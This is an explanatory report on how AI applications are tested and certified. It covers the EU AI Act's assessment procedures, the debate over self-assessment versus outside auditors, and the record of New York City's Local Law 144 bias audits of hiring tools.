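# Testing standards and third-party certification for AI applications: what has been proposed and what is missing

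## What it means to test and certify an AI system

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies that maintain the field's vocabulary, define conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" (ISO/IEC, 2020). Household appliances, lifts, laboratories, food factories and welders all go through some form of it. Regulators, standards committees and testing companies are now trying to extend the practice to artificial intelligence, such as programs that rank job applicants, read X-rays or answer customers' questions. The provider is the party that puts such a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the party that uses it.

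Most of the vocabulary comes from manufactured goods, and it is easiest to learn there.

### From requirement to certificate: a coffee maker

A draft guide to certification schemes (ISO/IEC, 2025) divides an assessment into steps. The assessor first plans the work and picks samples, then gathers evidence by testing, inspecting or auditing, then reviews it and makes a decision. If the decision is positive, the assessor issues a statement of conformity, such as a certificate. Surveillance may follow, which means repeating some of the checks to keep the statement valid.

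A coffee maker with the German GS mark goes through all of these steps. The mark, short for *geprüfte Sicherheit* ("tested safety"), is voluntary, but German law sets the conditions for using it.

Under German product safety law, a machine must not endanger anyone who uses it in a foreseeable way. No laboratory can measure that directly, so standards break it down into measurable requirements, such as how hot the handle may get or what has to happen when the machine runs dry. A lot depends on which standard the assessor picks. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element, so a pot can pass and still be electrically unsafe.

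The test method then specifies how much water goes in, how long the machine runs and where the thermometer sits. Two laboratories that follow the same method should get roughly the same number. That number is the test result, and it applies only to the machine tested. ISO/IEC strictly separate test results from the statement of conformity, which can cover a whole product line. To get from a test result to that statement, someone must judge that the sample was suitable, that the laboratory used the right requirements and that the evidence is good enough.

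For the GS mark, a GS body, which is a testing organisation with a permit from the German authorities, makes that judgement. Under the rules of ZEK (2022), the committee in which these organisations agree on common practice, the GS body must examine a prototype and then visit the factory to see whether its equipment, staff and internal checks allow the manufacturer to build machines like the prototype. A manufacturer that does not check incoming parts and finished machines cannot get the mark. The certificate is valid for at most five years.

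After that the GS body carries out checks, normally once a year, at the factory or on machines from a warehouse or the market. What it does next depends on what it finds:

- If a measuring instrument is properly calibrated but badly labelled, the GS body points this out and looks again next time.
- If a fault might affect safety, the GS body can suspend the certificate until the matter is clear. The manufacturer may still sell machines that already carry the mark but may not put it on new ones.
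- If the manufacturer has changed a safety-relevant component, the GS body will usually withdraw the certificate, and machines in stock with the mark may no longer go on sale.

### Who does the assessing

The vocabulary distinguishes assessments by the assessor's relation to the product.

| Type | Who carries it out | Example | Name of the resulting statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party | The provider, or someone acting under its control | The manufacturer tests its coffee maker and signs for it | Declaration |
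| Second-party | Someone with a user's interest in the product | A hotel chain tests a sample before placing an order | No special name |
| Third-party | A body independent of the provider and without a user's interest | A GS body tests the coffee maker | Certification |

According to ISO/IEC, a consultant whom the provider hires and directs is still doing first-party assessment. A regulator acting on behalf of consumers counts as a second party. A statement of conformity, even from a third party, is not in itself a legal guarantee.

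An appliance sold in Europe can carry both the CE mark and the GS mark, which illustrate the difference between first-party and third-party assessment. Manufacturers of most products with the CE mark check and declare conformity themselves, while the GS mark always involves an outside body, according to *Questions and answers about the GS mark* by BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety.

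Accreditation is a third party's confirmation that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in particular activities, so a laboratory accredited for household appliances has not shown that it can assess AI. Each EU state has one national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, calls accreditation "the last level of public control" in the system. Accreditation bodies declare for themselves that they meet the standard for accreditors, as Carnahan and Phelps note, and their peers in other countries may evaluate them. A notified body is an assessment body that an EU state has designated to carry out assessments under EU law.

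### The same chain for an AI application

The first difficulty in testing or certifying an AI system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, is deciding what criteria it should meet. Most lists of criteria for AI go back to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. The guidelines name seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. They are not law, and they set no limits that a system could pass or fail. The group later turned them into a self-assessment questionnaire, which an auditor cannot formally verify either. Still, many catalogues of criteria use the same headings with small changes.

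The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, made part of this binding, with duties that depend on risk. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives the usual summary in four tiers. Systems of unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, are illegal. High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties, limited-risk systems such as chatbots must meet transparency rules, and minimal-risk systems face no additional rules. Only the high-risk tier requires a conformity assessment (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs a third-party assessment under other EU law, such as certain machines, toys and medical devices. A system is also high-risk if it is used in a listed area such as employment, education or critical infrastructure, unless it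 poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that ranks applicants is high-risk because of the area it is used in, and Article 43 of the Act determines whether an outside body takes part in its assessment.

Standards rank below the law, but in the EU some of them have a special legal effect. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called presumption of conformity.

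Agarwal and Nene use fairness to trace the remaining steps from the law through a standard, an assessment procedure and measuring tools to a certificate. For the ranking program, the steps might start with a law that forbids discrimination. A standard has to turn that into a quantity, and one candidate is the share of women who are shortlisted divided by the share of men. Suppose the program shortlists 30 of 100 male test applicants and 24 of 100 comparable women. The ratio is 0.8. Somebody has to decide before the test what ratio is high enough to pass. They also have to decide which applicants count as "comparable", since that affects the ratio, whereas measuring the temperature of a handle requires no such decisions beforehand.

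The test procedure then has to specify which job applications the tester feeds in, how many, and for which jobs. Agarwal and Nene find that standardised procedures of this kind and certification processes are largely missing. They list some exceptions, including an Indian standard for rating the fairness of AI systems from the telecommunications department where Agarwal works.

ISO/IEC warn that when a certification scheme lets assessors choose their methods, assessments under it can differ significantly. Very detailed rules are more consistent, but they apply to fewer products and can hold up improvements. An AI scheme can hardly avoid inconsistent assessments because so few test procedures have been agreed. Two competent certifiers could test the same ranking program with different applicants and reach different conclusions without either breaking a rule.

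If the system passes, the certificate should identify it precisely, which for software means including the version, and state the purpose for which the assessor examined it. Surveillance then involves repeating enough of the tests to show that the result still holds.

### What exactly has the certificate?

Certifiers assess at least three different kinds of things, and much of the confusion about AI certificates comes from mixing them up. For example, a company can truthfully advertise that it is "certified" even if none of its products are.

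The first is a management system, meaning the way an organisation runs its processes, assigns responsibilities and corrects mistakes. The best-known standard for this is ISO 9001, which covers quality management. IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, and ISO, which publishes the standard, state in *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* that such a certificate does not imply certification of the product. It should give customers confidence that the organisation can consistently deliver what it promises, but individual products may still fall short. *Management System Standard Certification*, from the British certifier BSI, allows clients to print the mark on vehicles and business cards but never on products. ZEK likewise does not let GS bodies accept an ISO 9001 certificate in place of their own regular checks, because those checks have to establish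 whether the quality measures work for the particular product that carries the mark.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, a provider must show an auditor that it has procedures for developing and running AI. The auditor does not have to measure, for example, how a program that ranks job applicants treats women.

A product certificate, by contrast, is evidence about some properties of one product, and only weak evidence about how its maker will handle the next one. It may also cover less of the product than a buyer assumes. The GS mark on a coffee maker covers safety and allows no conclusion about performance or durability. BAuA adds that bicycle locks generally do not get the mark, because buyers might take "tested safety" to mean security against theft.

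Certificates for people confirm that someone has the skills for a job. Carnahan and Phelps mention a food safety exam for workers in food factories, and similar exams exist for people who test AI. A certified tester may still test poorly, or work for a company that ignores the findings.

Management-system certificates still have value for software, and there is a good argument that product tests alone are worse. CEN-CENELEC report that under the earlier EU medical device directives, manufacturers could legally choose routes built around product testing, but notified bodies expected a full assessment of the quality system as well if the device contained software. They reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so the assessor also has to examine how the manufacturer develops it and monitors it after sale. The current regulations no longer make this assessment mandatory, yet CEN-CENELEC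 know of no maker of software devices that chooses the product-testing routes. A buyer of an AI system therefore has reason to ask for evidence about both the system and the organisation behind it.

### Why learned systems resist one-off inspection

Exhaustive testing is already out of reach for a payroll program. AI systems that learn from data add further difficulties.

Trained AI systems learn their behaviour from examples. In ordinary software, an inspector can usually trace a wrong result to a rule that a programmer wrote, but a trained model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that nobody wrote and that are hard to interpret. If a company's past hires were mostly men, a ranking program trained on them can learn to mark down applicants who mention a women's football club, even though no line of code mentions women or football.

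Testers also have no complete specification to test against. Developers often use machine learning precisely because they cannot spell out the task as rules. A car's camera system should recognise pedestrians, including those who are in a wheelchair, wearing a carnival costume or half hidden behind a bus, but no document lists every way a pedestrian can look. If the system succeeds on 10,000 test images, that is evidence that it will succeed on similar images, but nobody can say exactly which images are similar.

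Many systems, especially those built on language models, are non-deterministic. They choose partly at random among likely outputs, so the same question can produce a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. One successful run therefore proves little, and the tester has to estimate how often the system fails. If a chatbot answers a question about the dose of a medicine correctly in 100 out of 100 independent runs, its error rate could still be almost 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

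An AI system's performance depends on its setting far more than an appliance's does. A coffee maker works much the same in any kitchen with the right voltage. A program that reads chest X-rays may do well in the hospital that supplied its training images but worse in one with different scanners and older patients. The staff matter too, since doctors in one hospital may check every result while those in another accept them all.

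AI systems can change after certification. ISO/IEC cite significant change over time as a reason for surveillance, and they advise that schemes cover how far an object may change before it needs a new assessment. With coffee makers, the main worry after certification is that later copies will differ from the prototype. Copies of a program are identical, so the worry is instead that the program itself will change. A system can get worse with no change to its code because the data or the world around it has shifted, which is called drift. More often, someone changes the system on purpose, and that may not be the provider. For example, a company may have a certificate for a customer-service program that sends every question to another firm's language model. If that firm replaces the model, the program will give different answers even though the company has not changed its own code.

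## Whether an outside reviewer should be required

The EU AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems, including programs for ranking job applicants, assess their own systems. Well before the Act passed, people disagreed about whether self-assessment was enough. *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* (Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel), a white paper from the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme on the situation in November 2020, argues that the duty to certify should depend on how critical an application is. The TÜV association, which represents Germany's large private testing companies, wants outside assessment to be the rule for high-risk AI, and its members would earn money from it. The KI-Bundesverband, an association of German AI companies, has a seal that only requires members to commit to principles such as transparency, safety and data protection. The white paper finds the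 seal's criteria too thin but calls them a starting point.

Other scholars doubt that private auditors are the right reviewers. They have had plenty of evidence to draw on since July 2023, when New York City became the first place in the world to require independent audits of commercial hiring software.

### Providers have reasons to pass themselves

A provider that tests its own system has a financial interest in the result. If its ranking program favours men, it has to delay the launch, pay for retraining or lose the customer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with a prototype procedure, argues for outside review mainly because it reduces this conflict of interest and makes the result more credible. The paper counts anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system as a third party. This definition is looser than the ISO/IEC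 one, and probably too loose, since a colleague from another department still works for the same employer.

Critics reply that outside review just moves the conflict of interest to the auditor. The provider usually chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire them, so an auditor who fails too many clients risks losing business. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) lists related worries from the literature. Companies may capture the auditors they pay, and auditors may engage in "discrimination-hacking", which means picking the data or model version that gives the most favorable results. Similar problems have occurred in another field: *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) cites research on air pollution that found false data from both regulated firms and third-party auditors. External auditors also tend to see less than insiders, and Kim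 and colleagues concede that they may not get the data they need.

Whether an auditor paid by the provider can be trusted depends largely on who supervises the auditor. Coffee maker manufacturers also pay for the GS mark, but the testing organisation needs a state permit to award it. Heesen and colleagues want Germany's national accreditation body to accredit AI certifiers in the same way, and they would have a public body handle the most sensitive certifications. This supervision answers the objection about payment reasonably well. The access problem needs a separate rule requiring the provider to hand over what the auditor asks for.

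### Buyers cannot see what they are getting

An employer buying a program that ranks job applicants sees a demonstration and a price, but not how the program treats groups that rarely apply. The employer won't learn much from using the program either, because it never finds out how good the rejected applicants were. A careless vendor can make the same promises as a careful one and has lower costs. A certificate from someone the buyer trusts lets the careful vendor show the difference. Heesen and colleagues similarly argue that certification could spare citizens some of the work of judging systems themselves.

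But a certificate can leave a buyer worse informed than before if the assessor checked little and the buyer assumes that the assessor checked everything. Scholars call the deliberate version "audit washing". Gerchick and colleagues found several examples of overclaiming in New York:

- A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version did not even give the number of applicants in each group.
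- A report that relied purely on test data came with a traffic-light dashboard, and every light was green.
- One auditor declared that tools had "passed" various standards, although for some of them the sex or race of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed anything.

These cases are bad, but they are also a reason to publish assessment figures. Outsiders could catch the overclaiming because the law had forced employers to post their figures. If the same vendors had assessed themselves in private, outsiders would have had nothing to check. Limiting the number of certification marks and punishing misuse also helps. Heesen and colleagues warn that many competing seals would confuse people and make each one less meaningful, and they want sanctions that courts can enforce.

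### Results that nobody can compare

If ten providers test their own ranking programs, they may well use ten sets of applicants and ten definitions of fairness, leaving buyers unable to compare the results. Kim and colleagues count comparability among the main benefits of a standard procedure over one-off audits. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) show why such a procedure is needed in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report funded by Google's philanthropic arm. They cite collections of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and over 200 US laws and regulations, and observe that companies don't know which rules to follow or which firms to hire to check their compliance.

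But an outside assessor can only apply a common method if one exists. In 2020 Heesen and colleagues found hardly any recognised standards concrete enough to certify against. They concluded that the established testing organisations and authorities could not yet certify AI applications, and that tools and expertise were often missing. There are more standards now, but Agarwal and Nene found that agreed test procedures are still scarce.

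Auditors can apply even a simple formula differently. New York's law divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, so the ratio should never exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54 per cent of the audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible for the comparison.

Supporters of mandatory review can answer that methods improve through use. That confusion came to light because eleven auditors had to apply the same formula and clients had to publish the results. Wright and colleagues likewise describe the New York law as a sandbox for auditing techniques. This is a good argument for requiring outside tests and publishing the results, but a weaker one for requiring certificates, because a certificate needs a pass mark that somebody can defend.

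### People who never chose the system

Job applicants do not buy the ranking program and cannot compare vendors. If most large employers use similar tools, applicants cannot easily avoid them by applying elsewhere. A voluntary certificate does little for applicants, since the employer decides whether to ask for one. This is probably the best reason to make outside review compulsory.

Heesen and colleagues' concept of criticality has two parts. The first is the possible harm to life and other legally protected interests, such as privacy and fair treatment. This part takes into account how likely and severe the harm is, how long it lasts and whether anyone can contain it. A system with many connections to other systems can spread harm further. The second part is how much choice people have, which depends on whether they can avoid the system, change its settings or switch to another product,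 and whether they know enough to do so. Criticality is higher when the possible harm is greater and people have less choice.

They do not treat this as simple arithmetic. A system that can kill remains highly critical even if people have many ways to intervene. A robot vacuum cleaner works entirely on its own while its owner is out, and that may be fine, but it becomes more critical if it collects data about the home and passes them on. The proposed checks rise with criticality:

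| Check, from least to most critical | Example |
|---|---|
| No certification; the provider may adopt a code or seal | Spam filter, plagiarism checker |
| Certification by an accredited third party | Algorithm that allocates university places |
| Certification by a public body | Credit scoring by a company with great market power |
| Official approval | Self-driving cars on public roads |
| Ban or restriction | Remote biometric identification |

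As a step between the first two levels, the state could require providers to commit to their own rules or agree on common ones. The company decides how critical its application is if certification is voluntary, but if certification is compulsory, the state decides or chooses who does.

The main objection to requiring an outside reviewer is cost. Heesen and colleagues admit that certification can keep start-ups and other small firms out of a market, and that competitors may gain an edge by using technology that needs no certificate. They also note that makers of conventional software sometimes skip improvements because recertifying the software is too expensive and laborious. That can hurt the people certification is meant to protect, for example when a skipped improvement would have fixed a fault.

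Part of their answer is the table, since most systems are uncritical and would need no certificate. They would also let a provider that replaces one component have only that component reassessed, including how it works with the rest of the system, and they would lengthen the intervals between checks for systems that show no irregularities. This helps a vendor that sells one program to hundreds of employers much more than a small company that builds a critical system for a single customer and has to recover the whole cost of the assessment from that sale.

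### What happened when New York City required audits

Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in New York City. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

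The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people, or scores them above the median, for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. The ranking program from the previous section, which shortlisted 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, has an impact ratio of 0.8 for women. This is exactly the threshold of the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which US federal agencies generally treat any lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact.

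Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although it may be liable under other discrimination laws. The auditor therefore measures and reports the ratio but does not certify the tool.

Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not. According to earlier research that Gerchick and colleagues cite, industry lobbying helped shape this definition.

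In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The researchers chose the employers at random from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, as a dedicated applicant might, and the researchers then checked the students' findings.

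Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

The study cannot show how many employers broke the law. The students found no report for about 95 per cent of employers, but an employer without a report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is not covered, or may have hidden the report too well for the students to find. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 answered, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell how many of the others should have. The study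 does show that applicants will rarely find the information the law was supposed to give them.

The published results looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Selective publication is a likely reason. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. Withholding a bad ratio may be rational, since publishing it can attract a discrimination lawsuit that costs more than the fine for posting nothing.

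Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 of them in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, about 30 per report. A report with 29 ratios at or above 0.8 and one below it counts towards Gerchick's 53 per cent.

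Gerchick and colleagues also examined how reliable the ratios are, and the biggest problem was missing data. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose 20 more people applied through the ranking program without stating their sex, and all 20 were women. If the program rejected them all, it shortlisted 24 of 120 women, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.67. If it shortlisted them all, the ratio rises to 1.22. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds wherever an audit gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. That case is unrealistic, as they acknowledge, because it assigns all the missing people to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, 28 per cent of the ratios were below 0.8.

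Some audits had little to do with the tool. The law allows test data if an employer has too few real applicants, and 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Audits with real applicants could pool data from several employers, so an employer might post an audit that covered few or none of its own applicants. In 62 per cent of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the tool was for. Without version numbers, they also could not tell whether a tool had changed between one year's audit and the next.

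In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city agency that enforces Local Law 144, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The agency relied mostly on complaints and received very few. DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test complaints through the city's hotline, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

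The agency had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and how companies posted results.

This comparison is good evidence that the agency's checks were poor. It does not show how common violations are among employers in general, because the 32 companies came from lists of published audits that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Those lists could not include companies that had ignored the law completely. The 17 violations also remain "potential", since the agency declined to commit to investigating them fully.

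The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The lack of evidence means little because the agency had hardly looked for any. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt, who report these details, work for a consultancy that sells Local Law 144 audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

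Nobody has measured whether the law reduced discrimination. The law tested a duty to measure and publish. It isn't a fair test of mandatory certification, because no auditor had to decide whether a tool was acceptable. Several of the law's flaws look fixable. Gerchick and colleagues propose a central public register, a standard format with version numbers, and a rule that old audits stay online. A sceptic could answer that lobbying and thin budgets produced these flaws and will do the same to the next law. This objection is serious, and it applies to any scheme in which an agency has to check up on the auditors.

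Connecticut's new law, SB5, builds on New York's but requires employers to notify people instead of commissioning bias audits, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Courts may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. The rules for hiring tools take effect in October 2027.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Enforcement may also get tougher, since the agency now has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making as one of the commissioner's early priorities.

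### Auditing a developer is a different job

The newest demands for outside audits concern companies that develop the most capable AI models. Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require large developers of such models to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

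The federal commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, which raises the same worry about payment as in New York.

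An audit of internal controls examines a company, as does the audit behind a management-system certificate. It might establish, for example, that the company tests each new model for dangerous capabilities and that someone has the authority to stop a release. If a vendor uses that model to build a program that ranks job applicants, the program's fairness also depends on the vendor's instructions to the model, who applies and what recruiters do with the list, so someone has to test the program in the setting where it is used. A certificate for the program would not show whether the model's developer would notice a dangerous capability.

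The two kinds of review could still complement each other. Wright and colleagues note that auditors of hiring tools typically cannot access the developer's training data or the software's inner workings. An auditor with access to the developer could confirm some of what an application's certifier must take on trust, such as whether the developer announces model changes before making them.

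## Finding out which assessment EU law prescribes

The EU's AI Act assigns an assessment procedure to each kind of high-risk AI system, so a provider cannot freely choose between testing a system in-house and hiring a certifier. To find the right procedure, the provider checks whether the system is high-risk under Article 6, whether the exception in Article 6(3) applies and, if it doesn't, which procedure Article 43 prescribes.

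Guides written before the summer of 2026 can be wrong about which assessment applies, because the law has since changed. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 in listed areas such as employment, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. It also changed Article 43's rules for AI in products.

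### Is the system high-risk?

The Act only covers AI systems, roughly meaning software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. For these systems, the required assessment depends largely on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot narrow that purpose by ruling out hiring in its terms of service if its advertising shows the product ranking applicants. A chatbot that its provider markets for all kinds of office work, without consistent limits, can count as high-risk too. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

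A system is high-risk either because of the product it belongs to or because of the area it is used in. The product route applies if the AI system is a product under one of the laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party assessment of the product.

Lifts always need an outside assessment, so the remaining question is whether the AI in a lift is a safety component. A program that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger is one, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Under the new Article 6(1a), a program that serves only convenience or efficiency, such as one that decides which lift answers a call, is not. But if a fault in that program could send the lift off with its doors open, Article 6(1b) makes it a safety component. The European Union also added that an outside assessment doesn't count for this purpose if the product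 needs it only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

Annex III lists the areas, which include biometrics and law enforcement as well as employment. Besides narrow procedural tasks, the exception in Article 6(3) covers systems that improve work a person has already finished, or that prepare an assessment without materially influencing the decision. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the exception does not apply to systems that profile people. Human oversight alone does not qualify a system for the exception either, because oversight does not change the system's purpose.

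A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the reasoning, but the provider does not need their approval first.

If the system is high-risk, Article 43 leads to one of these procedures:

| Why the system is high-risk | Procedure | Does a notified body take part? |
|---|---|---|
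| Biometrics, and the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | Only under Annex VII |
| Biometrics, and such standards are missing or the provider applies only some of them | Annex VII | Yes |
| Any other area in Annex III | Annex VI | No |
| A product law in Section A of Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices | The product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually |
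| A product law in Section B of Annex I, such as those on cars, aircraft and now machinery | Outside Article 43; the product law decides | Depends on the product law |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can issue itself if standards are missing. A system that falls under both Section A and Annex III follows the product law.

### What the provider or the notified body has to do

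Annex VI describes internal control, a first-party assessment that requires no outside review before the system goes on sale. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 of the Act. It then checks the technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Finally, it confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after release match the documentation. If all these checks succeed, the provider signs a declaration of conformity.

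Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can access the training and test data where it needs them, and it can demand further tests or run its own.

The notified body also returns for surveillance and may test the system again. Jacobs and colleagues note that Annex VI has no equivalent, since the provider only has to assess its quality management system once. They consider surveillance essential, partly because it only becomes clear over time whether a company follows its own procedures.

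### A program that screens CVs

A program that ranks job applicants by their CVs falls under the employment entry in Annex III. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises its recruitment part as covering placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that a tool can be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision, provided the tool materially influences that decision. A ranking does, because recruiters may never open the CVs at the bottom. The program also uses personal data to evaluate people, which is profiling, so it cannot qualify for the exception. A program that only copies names and dates from CVs into a uniform table would be much more likely to qualify.

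Article 43 therefore prescribes internal control. The vendor can pay for a voluntary certificate but still has to complete the Annex VI procedure.

An employer also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the ranking program, or if it sets up a general chatbot that was not high-risk to rank applicants. The chatbot's original provider must then normally hand over documentation and allow access for testing. Under the amended Article 25, it does not have to if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The employer may then have to carry out internal control without that documentation, which seems close to impossible to do well.

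The date of sale matters too. The high-risk rules do not apply if the vendor puts the program on the market before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design from then on. One copy sold before that date also exempts later copies of the same type and model. If the program is intended for public authorities, the vendor and the authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Before the law passed, Soares (2026) warned in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some of the most sensitive systems could stay outside oversight permanently. That is a real possibility for programs that vendors rarely change. Most hiring software changes often, so its exemption may not last long, depending on which changes count as significant.

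### Face recognition while the standards are missing

Suppose a stadium operator wants cameras that compare visitors' faces with photographs of banned fans. Data protection law or the AI Act's prohibitions may rule this out, and a high-risk classification does not make a use lawful. If the use is lawful, the system counts as remote biometric identification, which falls under the biometrics entry in Annex III. Stewards will stop people because of a match, so the provider can hardly claim that the system does not materially influence decisions.

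The procedure now depends on the standards. By October 2026, CEN-CENELEC had published only one of the requested harmonised standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. That standard does not cover the requirements on data or accuracy, so the provider must use Annex VII and find a notified body unless further standards or common specifications arrive in time.

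If the provider or another company in its corporate group developed the general-purpose AI model behind the system, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment. The AI Office passes the work on to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. Different rules apply to systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities.

Once the standards are complete, the same provider may apply all of them and switch to internal control. It then has a strong reason to do so, because internal control avoids the cost and scrutiny of an outside body.

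The vendor of the CV program assesses itself whether or not standards exist, but for now it has fewer agreed criteria to use. If a lack of standards is a good reason to require an outside assessor for face recognition, it should also be a good reason to require one for hiring software, where the vendor has just as much room to pick criteria that suit it.

### AI inside lifts, toys and machines

Lifts and toys already go through a conformity assessment, and the EU wanted to spare manufacturers a second one. The AI Act therefore borrows the existing procedures and adds its own requirements to them. Most product laws assemble these procedures from eight standard modules, A to H, some of which have variants:

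- **Module A:** the manufacturer checks its own design and production.
- **Modules B and C:** a notified body examines a specimen, and the manufacturer ensures that later copies match it.
- **Module G:** a notified body examines each individual product.
- **Module H:** a notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality assurance. The variant H1 adds an examination of the design and is close to Annex VII of the AI Act.

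Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body but wrote in their own names, mapped which procedures apply to which products. They made a table with 31 procedures and parts of procedures in the rows and product categories in the columns, and marked every combination that the product laws allow. For toys, the table shows Module A if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards, and Modules B and C if it does not. Module H1 is available only for lifts and cableways.

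The table shows how much the AI Act's risk classes depend on older laws. If a product law does not require an outside assessment, AI in that product is not high-risk under the product route, even if it is a safety component. Most of these laws predate the AI Act, and their drafters mostly did not have AI in mind. Jacobs and colleagues object that AI can make a product much riskier than it used to be. The objection is sound, and a recital in the AI Act itself states that product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI. The EU's approach is simpler, however, because a manufacturer does not have to reconcile two separate assessments.

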